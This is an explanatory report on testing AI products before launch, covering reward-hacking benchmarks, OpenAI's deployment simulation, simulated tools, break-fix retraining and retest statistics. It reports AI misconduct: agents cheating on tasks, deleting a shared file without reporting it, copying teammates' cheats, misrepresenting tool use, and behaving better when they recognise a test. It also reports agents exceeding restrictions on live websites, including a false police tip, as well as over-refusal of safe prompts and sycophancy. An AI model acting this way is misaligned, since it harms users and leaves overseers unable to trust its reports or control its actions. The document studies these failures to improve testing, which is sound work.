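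Microsoft had restricted the product to conditions it understood better. It also left a margin, as aircraft makers do, since the limit was a third of the conversation length at which it had reported trouble. The limit worked without anyone having to explain or repair the underlying behaviour, so it was a quick remedy. But it also ended long conversations that were going well, and users asked for them back. Microsoft raised the limit to six turns on 21 February and then in further steps, reaching 30 by June.

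A cap on turns is only a rough boundary. Microsoft said the user's tone contributed to the problem as well as the conversation's length, and a user can be provocative within five turns. A single message can also be very long, so a cap on turns doesn't strictly limit length.

### What an average hides about an agent

For an agent, which carries out tasks with tools, the conditions include the files it can change, how someone checks its work and its starting instructions. These conditions strongly affect reward hacking, or cheating, in which the agent finds a way to appear successful without properly doing what the user wanted.

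The security company Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, reports how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. Each model's rate is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, 62.8%. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and didn't report it.

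A gap that wide is hard to explain by chance, but smaller gaps may mean little. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its exact rank among models with similar scores is uncertain.

An average of 4% over 25 scenarios could come from an agent that cheats 4% of the time in every scenario, or from one that always cheats in one scenario and never in the other 24. The second agent would be a good choice for a company whose work never resembles the bad scenario, but a very bad one for a company whose work mostly does. Very low and very high averages leave fewer possibilities. GPT-6.2 Astra can't have cheated in more than about 20% of runs in any one scenario, because that alone would produce its average even if it never cheated in the others. Gemini 3.8 Flash must have cheated at least once in 16 or more of the 25 scenarios.

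Failures sometimes cluster in a few situations. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes running Claude Fable 5.2 through an unfinished benchmark of situations that tempt an agent to cheat. The model cheated about 10% of the time on average, but nearly all of this came from two environments, and the rate in almost every other was close to zero. The model then also exploited weaknesses in the scoring of a separate programming task, so the near-zero rates did not hold everywhere else. peralice calls the results, from a couple of days' work, very tentative.

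Faisal reports that Gray Swan publishes results for each environment as well as the averages, so a buyer can look for the environments most like their own work. These detailed results are less certain than the averages, because Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario only five times. Five runs without cheating are consistent with a cheating rate of up to 45% on that variant. The averages give every scenario equal weight, regardless of how often users would set such a task or how much damage the cheating would do.

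A team can change one condition across the same set of tasks to find differences that an average hides. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) did this for the security company Dreadnode, testing 22 models on 23 hacking exercises that required breaking into a system to find hidden text. Some models searched the internet for published solutions or read the answer from the files that ran the test. Kouremetis used three sets of instructions: the basic task, the task with an order to solve it legitimately, and the task with a list of forbidden behaviour and a warning that cheating meant automatic failure.

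The overall rate of cheating fell from 33.0% under the mildest instructions to 8.5% under the strictest, but it rose in four of the models. The cheating that remained also shifted from searching the web towards probing the systems that ran the test, so a developer who measured only web searches would have thought the instructions worked better than they did. The four increases are less certain than the overall fall. The study's 1,518 runs include only 23 per model under each set of instructions, one for each exercise, so a few extra cases of cheating could be luck.

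Whether a model behaves acceptably can even depend on what it is told about the test. In one of peralice's environments, telling Fable 5.2 at the start that it was in a benchmark of agent behaviour cut its cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line cut the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53% (Fable 5.1).

### Directions nobody thought to vary

Varying one condition at a time covers very few of the possible combinations. Suppose the pharmacy's team has ten conditions with five possible values each, which makes nearly 9.8 million combinations. Starting from a typical conversation and changing one condition at a time would test only 41 of them.

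A limit found by testing one condition at a time may not hold when conditions interact. In an aircraft, a level turn banked at 60 degrees raises the stalling speed by about 41%, so a pilot who knew only the figure for straight flight could stall at a speed that seemed safe. An AI assistant might likewise cope with long conversations in English and short ones in Spanish but not with long ones in Spanish. Software testers choose combinations so that every pair of values occurs together at least once, which for ten conditions takes only a few dozen combinations. This would test Spanish and a long conversation together, but it could still miss a failure that occurs only when three particular values are combined.

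More planning won't help testers find failures that depend on a condition they haven't listed, and they might easily leave out an agent's teammates. Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) describes 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, built on six leading models, that could see a shared record of one another's work. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing that a teammate's cheat had been accepted.

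Vaid then changed only the label on the cheat. Nearly every agent copied a cheat labelled as accepted, but most also copied one labelled as rejected. The effect carried over to a new problem with an empty record. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

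A team could have tested such an agent alone, across every language, task and length of conversation, and drawn a wide envelope with narrow confidence intervals, but still been wrong about how the agent would behave in a group. A map of an envelope should therefore list the conditions that the testers held fixed. For the pharmacy's assistant, these might include working without other agents and talking to one customer at a time.

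## Can tests before launch predict what users will meet?

Mapping a product's envelope shows where it fails, but not how often users will meet those conditions. If the pharmacy's assistant mixes up prescriptions after 20 exchanges, the number of wrong orders depends on how many customers chat for that long before asking for a refill. A red team can't tell how many will, because it deliberately chooses unusual queries and repeats the ones that work. It may also overlook failures that no attacker would bother to cause, such as the flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in 2025.

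To estimate how often failures will occur in ordinary use, a company needs to test the model on ordinary queries. If it is replacing an older model, it already has many of these from people's conversations with that model. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe how OpenAI replays such conversations with an unreleased model, a method they call deployment simulation.

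### Replaying old conversations with a new model

The method has five steps.

1. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, after removing identifying details. They keep each conversation up to the chosen message and delete the rest.
2. The unreleased model reads this opening and writes the next answer.
3. An automated audit searches the new answers for kinds of failure that nobody has listed yet.
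4. The researchers add any new kinds to their list, freeze the grading instructions for each kind, and count. The share of answers that fail is the forecast.
5. If the company releases the model, the researchers run the same graders on real conversations with it and compare the results with the forecast.

The pharmacy could do this when it moves its assistant to a newer model. Suppose it replays the 20,000 conversations from its preview and its pharmacists confirm 12 dangerous answers. The forecast is then 0.06%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.03% to 0.10%. The pharmacy doesn't have to weight the failures as it would after a search, because the openings already contain each kind of question as often as users asked it.

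The method stops after one new answer, so it can't show how a user would have reacted to that answer. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement in the estimates.

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. All came from users who let OpenAI use their chats to improve its models. The researchers left out business accounts, software built on OpenAI's models and conversations with attached files, so the results provide little evidence about those uses. They tracked 20 kinds of failure, including forbidden content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and misleading conduct, such as inventing the result of a web search.

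### How accurate were the forecasts?

Williams and colleagues compared deployment simulation with two simpler forecasting methods. One used OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a set of real queries that had made earlier models fail. The other used the previous model's rate of each failure as the forecast for the new model.

The direction of change, whether a failure will become more or less common, is the easiest thing to forecast. Among the nine kinds of forbidden content that the Challenging Prompts covered, there were 13 cases in which the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), and the Challenging Prompts did so in seven (54%). Across all 20 kinds of failure, deployment simulation correctly predicted the direction of about 84% of changes that large.

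Three of the Challenging Prompts' six misses were about extremist content. No model failed any of those prompts, so they gave no direction, which the researchers counted as a miss. Without those three cases, the lead over the Challenging Prompts is much smaller, at nine out of ten against seven.

A collection of old failures can mislead. GPT-5.2 had failed 7.7% of the Challenging Prompts about non-violent crime, while GPT-5.4 passed them all but still failed on other queries. Extrapolating from such results gave a forecast of 0.7 failures per 100,000 answers. Deployment simulation gave a forecast of 12.0, and the actual rate was 11.4.

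The table shows three of the better forecasts for GPT-5.4 and three of the worse ones, in failures per 100,000 answers.

| Kind of failure | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about what a tool returned | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
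| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The typical error was modest. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), an earlier summary of the work, gives a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a failure that occurs 10 times in 100,000 answers might be forecast to occur 15 or 6.7 times.

But deployment simulation was no better overall than assuming that nothing would change. Its prediction was closer to the actual rate than the previous model's rate was for only 11 of the 20 kinds of failure, and its average score was slightly worse. Nine of the 20 rates changed by a factor of less than 1.5 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and it is hard to predict better than the old rate when little changes. Of the 11 rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, deployment simulation predicted eight better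 than the old rate did. This advantage would be more useful if developers could tell before launch which rates would change.

Williams and colleagues registered their first GPT-5.4 forecasts before the model's release, but these were not significantly better than either alternative on their main statistical measure. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April 2026, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The figures in the table come from this second set. The forecasts for the earlier models were retrospective, and they account for nine of the 13 cases behind the 92%.

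### Calculator hacking

The worst forecast was for a failure that first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model would use its web browsing tool to do a calculation while behaving as though it had searched for something. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking. The calculation may be correct, but a user who believes the model looked something up may trust the answer more than they should.

The simulation predicted a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 answers for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The rate tripled from GPT-5.2's 11.0, although the simulation had predicted a fall.

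To find the source of such errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. A perfect simulation would reproduce the real failure rates, because neither the model nor the users have changed. Any gap must come from the simulated surroundings, such as a browsing tool that works differently. The researchers could then separately measure the effect of using GPT-5.2's conversations instead of GPT-5.4's.

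Most of the largest errors arose because the tests did not perfectly reproduce the live product's surroundings. If they had, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main fault was generating the simulated answers with different software from the live product's. They have since corrected this. If they are right, later forecasts should be much better, but they can only confirm this with another release.

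Calculator hacking was also the only test of whether the audit in step 3 can find a new kind of failure. The audit, run on a simulation of GPT-5.1, would have found calculator hacking before the release. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the researchers already knew about the problem and it was fairly common.

For GPT-5.4, an audit of about 700,000 real conversations found no new kind of failure. A kind that occurs in 2.9 of every 100,000 conversations would appear about 20 times in the audit, and almost certainly at least ten times. The researchers therefore concluded that no new kind was that common, but they had to assume that the audit never misses a kind that appears ten or more times.

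### When the judge and the users change the answer

A forecast can match the measured failure rate even when both are wrong, because the same graders score the simulation and the real conversations. Suppose a grader wrongly flags one safe answer in 10,000 as violent. That error would add 10 per 100,000 to both the forecast and the measured rate. The two would still agree, even though most of the 13.7 violent answers per 100,000 measured for GPT-5.4 would be harmless. Williams and colleagues used graders that OpenAI had already validated, but acknowledge that these may be imperfect.

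Some graders also rely on the model's reasoning. For example, they count a claim as made up when the reasoning indicates that it is untrue but the model presents it as true. If future models reason less openly, these graders could miss such failures before and after launch.

Users also change. Failure rates often varied more from week to week with the same model than from one model to the next, though OpenAI was also adjusting the product's instructions during those weeks. The researchers now think replaying only the most recent conversations may be better. Even those can't include questions that people will start asking only after the product can do something new.

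A company launching its first product has no old conversations to replay, and neither do outside auditors. So Williams and colleagues tried replaying 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average forecast was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Forecasts from WildChat were right 64% of the time about which of two models would do better, compared with 50% for guessing. An outsider could use WildChat for a rough check on a general chatbot. It would be less useful to the pharmacy before its preview, since few of the conversations are likely to resemble a refill request.

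### Models that recognise a test

Another advantage of real conversations is that they don't look like tests. A model's recognition that it is being tested, called evaluation awareness, can change how it behaves. In one of peralice's tests, for example, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated much less after learning that it was in a benchmark. A model that works this out for itself might behave better in the test than it will with users.

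Anthropic tested Claude Haiku 4.5 in extreme scenarios where a model might attempt a murder or frame someone for financial crimes. It withheld the full results because the model often remarked that it was in a test, according to an Anthropic passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. The company suspected that the model also recognised the test when it didn't mention it.

Ordinary tests of ability have the same problem. BrowseComp tests whether a model can find obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases where the model worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers. Recognizing a test in this way would make the model look more capable than it was, whereas in a safety test it might make the model look safer.

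Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in three ways, using answers from GPT-5.2. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each complete conversation was a test or real use. They checked the original model's reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. They also looked for any reasoning about how someone might be overseeing or grading it, which they call metagaming.

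| Measure | Real conversations | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|
| The separate copy calls it a test | 5.38% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.84–76.0% |

The separate copy usually relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. Its near-perfect score shows that the model can recognise a test when asked, but not that it was considering whether it was being tested while it answered, so the other two measures are useful.

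The rates in simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates in real ones on all three measures. The separate copy classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, according to OpenAI's summary.

In that comparison, GPT-5.2 was continuing its own earlier conversations. A new model has to continue conversations that contain an older model's answers, and it might notice the difference in style. The GPT-5.4 forecasts, in which GPT-5.4 continued GPT-5.2's conversations, are somewhat reassuring. GPT-5.4 mentioned being in an evaluation in its reasoning for 2.7 of every 100,000 simulated answers, compared with 2.2 in real use. Neither figure includes cases where the model was aware of an evaluation but didn't mention it in its reasoning.

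A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat the real internet as part of an exercise. While investigating earlier incidents in its cybersecurity tests, Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer to Claude Mythos 5 that it was not in a simulation. The model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still took offensive actions. So making a test more realistic doesn't guarantee that the model will act more carefully, and a test run on live systems can hurt someone.

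### Tests that act on the real world

A chatbot's answer during a test has no effect outside it, but an agent may send messages, change files or place orders, and what it does next depends on the results. If the tester connects the agent to live tools, a failure can cause the harm the test was meant to prevent. Simulated tools avoid that risk but may be unconvincing enough to change how the agent behaves.

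In October 2026 Anthropic published several examples of the first problem. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour by its Claude models:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting round a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee
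- using link-shortening services to get round limits on Claude's tool for fetching web pages

Some cases involved websites run by American federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July it used a form on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders to submit a tip suggesting that it might have information about one of them. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October, more than eleven weeks later.

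A copy of the police site would have made this test harmless, but nobody can copy every page that a random selection might reach. Anthropic stopped giving its evaluations internet access until it could guarantee control of its agents, according to Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026). That protects outsiders but makes the tests less realistic. Anthropic attributes most of the incidents to what it calls persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. If a simulated website lacked the restrictions of a real one, the model would have nothing to work around, so the tester might never see this behaviour.

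### Simulating an agent's tools

OpenAI tried to make simulated tools more convincing. Williams and colleagues took about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees working with Codex, the company's coding agent, and replayed the last turn of each with a newer model, GPT-5.5. Whenever the agent tried to use a tool, another model wrote the response the tool might have given.

The simulating model did much better when it had four kinds of help:

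- the record of the original session, so that it could repeat a result when the agent made the same request
- a copy of the program code as it stood at the time, on which it could run harmless commands
- a searchable collection of tool requests and responses from other sessions
- access to network services that let it read information but not change anything

The original record also includes failures such as a dropped connection. These are worth reproducing because unexpected tool failures often lead agents to misbehave.

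To measure realism, the researchers showed a judging model two versions of the same final turn, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. The judge picked simulated turns made without the extra help 11.6% of the time and those made with all of it 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

The judge and the simulator were both versions of GPT-5.4, so they may miss the same problems, which a different judge would notice. Better evidence comes from replaying GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4 itself, which gave failure rates close to those in the real sessions. But the original record helps less when the new model does something the old one never did. If GPT-5.5 tries to delete a database that GPT-5.4 left alone, the simulator has to invent what happens next, and a safety test most needs to be accurate about unfamiliar actions like this.

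### Synthetic customers at a bank

Companies with more ordinary products use simulation too. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Brazilian digital bank Nubank tests the assistants that help customers with their bank cards. Nubank uses a simulator called Snowglobe instead of replaying old conversations. Snowglobe plays customers who respond to whatever the assistant says, and it also makes up the responses from the bank's systems, so a conversation can continue for many turns without anyone ordering a real card.

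The researchers checked the simulator on four versions of an assistant that Nubank had already used, comparing 1,000 real conversations with 250 simulated ones for each version. An automated judge scored every conversation for five kinds of failure. The simulated scores ranked the best and worst versions correctly but swapped the middle two. The correlation between simulated and real scores was 0.74, which is weak evidence with only four versions, because unrelated scores would match at least that well about one time in eight. The simulation overestimated the worst version's failure score, at 55.6% compared with 43.7% in real conversations.

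The simulated customers wrote much more than real ones. In 89% of real conversations, the customer wrote 50 words or fewer in total, compared with 22% of simulated ones. Seven experts who read a mixture of the two correctly identified 42 of 50 real conversations and 35 of 50 simulated ones. Estimates of how often customers would meet a failure may therefore be unreliable if they come from these simulated conversations.

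Nubank uses the simulation for the easier job of deciding which versions to try with real customers. When it wanted a different model for its newer card assistant, it tested 29 configurations in more than 16,000 simulated conversations. The most promising model failed at looking up a card's status 35.2% of the time, compared with 2.4% for the existing one. The team reduced these failures by changing the model's instructions before trying it with customers. In the live trial, the share of customers who solved their problem without asking for a person rose by 8.8 percentage points, with no significant change in satisfaction.

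In an earlier live trial, customers were much happier with a newer assistant than with the one it replaced. The team had revised the newer assistant's instructions using simulated conversations, but it also handled more kinds of request, so the trial can't show how much of the gain came from simulation.

The simulator makes up the responses from the bank's systems, so it doesn't test those systems. An assistant could pass every simulated conversation and then fail because the real card service is slow or processes the same order twice. Similarly, simulated refills could show whether the pharmacy's assistant asks for the right medicine, but not whether the ordering system sends it.

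### What remains for the red team

Replaying conversations is a poor way to find very rare failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations has about a 10% chance of including it, and that single bad answer would then have to be found among a million. In a product with 100 million conversations a day, the failure would occur about ten times a day. In its experiments, OpenAI didn't expect to measure anything rarer than about one in 200,000 messages.

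The researchers suggest that later versions could replay more of the risky conversations and then correct for the imbalance, as importance sampling does. Extreme-value forecasting could also extend the results to rarer queries. Both methods would still depend on past conversations that are similar enough to the dangerous ones. If the pharmacy lets its assistant order medicines for the first time, no past conversation will show a scammer trying to redirect a delivery.

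A red team can invent that scammer and keep trying after a refusal, while a replay leaves the user's messages unchanged. Red-teaming is therefore better suited to finding rare, severe or new misuse, and deployment simulation is better suited to failures that ordinary users will meet often enough to be counted.

A team can also combine the two kinds of evidence. The pharmacy's red team found a question about two medicines containing paracetamol that got a dangerous answer about 15% of the time. Its search couldn't show how often customers ask such questions, but the preview conversations can. If 40 of the 20,000 contain a similar question, and the assistant fails on those questions equally often, about 0.03% of all conversations will include a dangerous answer of this kind. At 100,000 conversations a day, that is about 30 a day.

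## What happens when a failure is found?

The pharmacy's team expects the paracetamol failure to produce about 30 dangerous answers a day. Someone has to choose a repair, check that it worked and decide whether the assistant can launch.

Some failures can be fixed with an ordinary software repair. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that after Microsoft's red team found the outdated component in the AI video service, the developers installed a secure version and isolated it from the network. The paracetamol failure has no faulty component to replace, so the team has to choose among measures that each address part of the problem.

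### Six kinds of repair

| Repair | What it changes | What it can break | How far it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | The model's probabilities for many queries | Harmless answers, general quality | Similar queries, to an unpredictable distance |
| Filter | Which queries or answers get through | Reasonable requests that look dangerous | Anything the filter recognises, whatever caused it |
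| Changed instructions | The text the model reads before each conversation | Behaviour on unrelated requests | Every conversation, if the model follows them |
| Fewer tool permissions | What the product can do when it fails | Useful features | Every failure that needs the tool, including unknown ones |
| Narrower product | Which uses the developer allows | Legitimate uses outside the new limits | Every failure outside those limits |
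| Delay | When people are first exposed | Whatever good the product would have done | Everything, until the launch |

The pharmacy rents its model, so it probably can't retrain it. The pharmacy could instruct the model to check the ingredients of every product before answering. This takes minutes, but the model may lack the ingredient information, and instructions can have the opposite effect. In Kouremetis's hacking exercises, stricter instructions reduced cheating overall but increased it in four of the 22 models.

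A filter may work better here. Ordinary software could look up each product mentioned in the conversation in the pharmacy's database and hold back the answer if two of them share an ingredient. It would catch pairs that the red team never tried. It would miss a product that the customer describes only as "the blue cold tablets", and it would not catch wrong doses. Unless carefully designed, it would also block correct answers that warn against taking the two products together.

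Removing a permission protects against failures nobody has found yet. If the assistant can only draft refills, a hidden instruction can't make it place an order. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise developers to assume that a model given untrusted text could produce any output, and that a model given private information could reveal it. But removing the ordering tool wouldn't help the carer, because she would harm her father by following bad advice.

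The pharmacy could also narrow the product by sending questions about combining medicines to a pharmacist. Judging by the preview, pharmacists would get at least 200 extra questions a day. The software would have to recognise those questions, and any it missed would still go to the assistant.

Delay gives the team time to work on the other repairs, but it also deprives some customers of a correct warning they would have received late at night, when no pharmacist was available.

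Combining repairs helps most when they fail on different questions. If an instruction prevents 80% of the dangerous answers and a filter catches 90% of the rest, 2% remain, or about one every two days. But a misspelled brand name might cause both to fail, and then more than 2% would get through.

### Why retraining is not a patch

When programmers fix a faulty line of code, they can often show that the fault is gone and that the rest of the program works as before. Retraining a model is less precise. Developers train it on examples of better answers, adjusting its parameters to make those answers more probable. The same parameters produce all its other answers, so the probabilities also shift for queries outside the training examples.

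Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request 98% of the time and helps the other 2%, so the odds of a refusal are 49 to 1. If retraining raises the score for refusing by 3 relative to the score for helping, those odds are multiplied by e^3, or about 20. The table shows how the same shift would affect three queries.

| Query | Unwanted reply | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dangerous request the team found | Help | 2% | 0.1% |
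| A riskier wording of the same request | Help | 50% | 4.7% |
| A harmless question that resembles it | Refusal | 1% | 17% |

The repair looks excellent on the query that prompted it, but the riskier wording still fails about once in 21 tries, and the model now answers the harmless question much less reliably. In a real model the shift would vary between queries, and a wording unlike any of the training examples might hardly change. The formula that turns scores into probabilities never gives exactly zero, so retraining can make a failure very rare but can't rule it out.

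In 1972, Anderson's panel objected to patching security holes because testers never find all of them. With an AI model, even the failures that testers do find may only become less frequent after retraining.

### Microsoft's rounds of attack and repair

Developers try to make up for this by repeating the process. In *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training*, Haider, Perez-Becker and colleagues (2024) describe how Microsoft used this method, which they call a "break-fix" cycle, on Phi-3, a family of three language models with 3.8, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

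In each round, the training team assembled examples of safe behaviour, mixed them with ordinary training examples and retrained the models. It ran benchmarks to choose which versions to send to the red team, which worked independently. The red team used single requests and longer conversations, posing both as a typical user who asks directly for harmful content and as a more determined one who uses known jailbreaks. Its findings guided the next set of training examples.

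After several rounds, the models produced 75% less harmful content on average when given a set of the red team's prompts. They may have improved less against unfamiliar attacks, because the red team's findings had also guided the training. The red team had also written the prompts to cause failures, so both before and after, the models gave harmful answers much more often in these tests than they would to ordinary users.

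Results from other tests were less favorable. Microsoft had GPT-4 simulate hostile conversations and score the severity of the answers. The table shows, for the three Phi-3 models and the earlier Phi-2, the share of answers that reached a set severity.

| Test | Phi-2 | Phi-3 models |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing harmful text | 2.9% | 0.3–1.0% |
| Summarising harmful text | 14.4% | 10.0–11.2% |
| Jailbreaks | 15.0% | 10.7–12.3% |
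| Reproducing protected material | 24.0% | 24.0–25.3% |

The Phi-3 models were much less likely than Phi-2 to continue harmful text, but no less likely to reproduce material belonging to someone else. This suggests that the benefits of the repairs were uneven, though the table can't isolate their effect because Phi-2 and Phi-3 differ in more than their safety training.

The repaired models also refused many harmless requests. On XSTest, a benchmark with 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones, the 7-billion-parameter model refused 96.5% of the unsafe prompts and 26.4% of the safe ones, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% for the earlier Phi-2. Haider and colleagues describe this as a well-known trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, but the trade-off is much smaller in some models than in others. The largest Phi-3 model refused 79.0% of unsafe prompts and 12.4% of safe ones, while Meta's Llama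 3 refused 81.5% and only 2.4%.

Refusals in Microsoft's next models, Phi-3.5, carried over well between languages, but the larger model still had a serious weakness. When testers used role-play over several turns, it produced sexual and violent content, fake news and hate speech in every language tested, including English. Haider and colleagues also warn that, even after retraining, Phi-3 models can become repetitive or inconsistent in very long conversations, and they suggest that developers limit the number of turns.

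### Raising the cost of an attack

If no repair can guarantee safety, developers need another way to decide when a product is safe enough. Bullwinkel and colleagues borrow a standard from the economics of computer security, where defenders try to make a successful attack cost more than the attacker would gain. They cite theoretical and experimental work suggesting that a long enough prompt can elicit any output a model has some chance of producing. On this view, retraining can make jailbreaks more expensive but not impossible.

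Suppose an attack works once in 50 tries and a fix reduces that to once in 1,000. At one cent a try, the average cost of a success rises from 50 cents to $10. That would put off a spammer who makes $2 per success, but not a thief who expects to make $10,000 from one.

Bullwinkel and colleagues think repeated rounds of attack and repair can make systems even harder to attack. Because a repair can introduce new risks, they suggest that red-teamers and defenders working together continuously may achieve more than a single round of red-teaming. Laws can help too, by requiring better security and punishing attackers. They hope engineers will largely contain prompt injection, even if they don't eliminate it, as they have done with the buffer overflow, a software flaw that was a major problem in the early 2000s.

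Cost is a poor standard for failures without an attacker, such as the dangerous answer to the carer's question.

Making misuse harder is a poor standard when one success could be catastrophic. Bullwinkel and colleagues accept that an adversary with enough resources can defeat any system, and a group seeking a weapon that could kill thousands might commit almost any resources to getting it. Later attacks may also take much less effort than the first success, because anyone who learns the working query can skip the search. For such harms, a developer has stronger reasons to remove the capability or withhold the product than to make misuse harder.

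### Retesting the repair

Suppose a query failed 2% of the time before a repair, and the team now gets 100 safe answers in a row. If the repair had done nothing, this would still happen with a probability of 0.98^100, or 13%. To bring that below 5%, the team needs the smallest n for which

0.98^n < 0.05

Dividing ln 0.05 by ln 0.98 gives 148.3, so the team needs 149 safe answers.

Even 149 safe answers in a row are evidence only of some improvement. A repair that halved the failure rate to 1% would produce such a run about 22% of the time. By the rule of three, showing that the rate has fallen tenfold, to 0.2%, would take about 1,500 safe answers in a row.

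The team should choose the number of answers before testing. If one of the 149 fails, the team can't add a few more and stop when the result looks good. A team willing to accept one failure should plan for 236 answers, because an unrepaired query would have less than a 5% chance of failing at most once in that many.

These calculations assume that the true failure rate was 2%. If the team estimated that from two failures in 100 answers, the true rate could have been as low as 0.24%, and an unrepaired query would then give 149 safe answers in a row about 70% of the time. Red teams are especially likely to overestimate the rate because they select queries that have just failed, and some of those failures were bad luck. It is worth measuring the original product's failure rate more carefully before changing the product.

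Testing many queries creates another problem. If the team retests 40 queries that the repair did not improve, about two will pass by chance.

A retest needs the old queries, but they aren't enough. A model may learn to handle the examples it was trained on without learning to handle similar ones, and a filter's designers may have built it around those same examples. The team can check for this by withholding some failing queries from the people making the repair. If the failure rate drops from 15% to almost zero on the queries those people saw, but only to 10% on the others, the repair has barely generalised.

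Attackers will also adapt. Someone who knows about the ingredient filter might try misspellings, photographs or product names from another country, and ordinary customers will do the same by accident. The new tests should include attempts to bypass the repair, preferably by people who didn't design it, and harmless questions that resemble the dangerous one, to see what the repair has broken.

CSET's account of a December 2024 workshop describes red-team results as a snapshot of what can happen under particular conditions. The results may change when the model, its safeguards or the testers change, so a company that wants to track a product's safety has to test it regularly. CSET suggests testing a version without safeguards for comparison, and counting how many characters or words testers must change in a prompt to get past each version's safeguards. A repair that the smallest rewording can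 defeat has added little protection, though a small spelling change may be much harder to think of than a long rewrite.

### Deciding whether to launch

Suppose the pharmacy's filter reduces dangerous answers from 30 a day to three. Whether that is good enough depends on how severe the harm is, how often it happens, how many people are exposed and whether anyone can undo it.

Three dangerous answers a day add up to nearly 1,100 a year. Some could lead to permanent liver damage, whereas a pharmacist can correct a wrong refill.

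The pharmacy could offer the assistant to 1% of its customers first, which would reduce the expected number of dangerous answers to about 11 a year. This limits the total harm while the team watches the filter in real use. Each customer included still faces the same risk, so the pharmacy has to consider whether that is fair to them.

Releases also differ in whether they can be reversed. A company can withdraw a product that runs on its own servers, usually within a day or so. It can't recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so it should be more cautious before releasing one.

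Somebody also needs the authority to stop the launch. The pharmacy might give its chief pharmacist a veto and agree on acceptable failure rates before anyone sees the results. Otherwise, people who have spent months preparing the launch will find it easy to explain away a bad result.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had to make such a decision with conflicting evidence. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT. The updated model's responses were sycophantic, meaning that they were too focused on pleasing users. As well as flattering users, they validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) is the company's account of what went wrong.

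The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of memory and fresher data. One change rewarded the model for answers that got a thumbs-up from users and penalised those that got a thumbs-down. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This fits a general problem with retraining, since changes that look safe separately can have a different effect when combined.

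Before the launch, the automated tests generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, however, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They had not been asked to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time.

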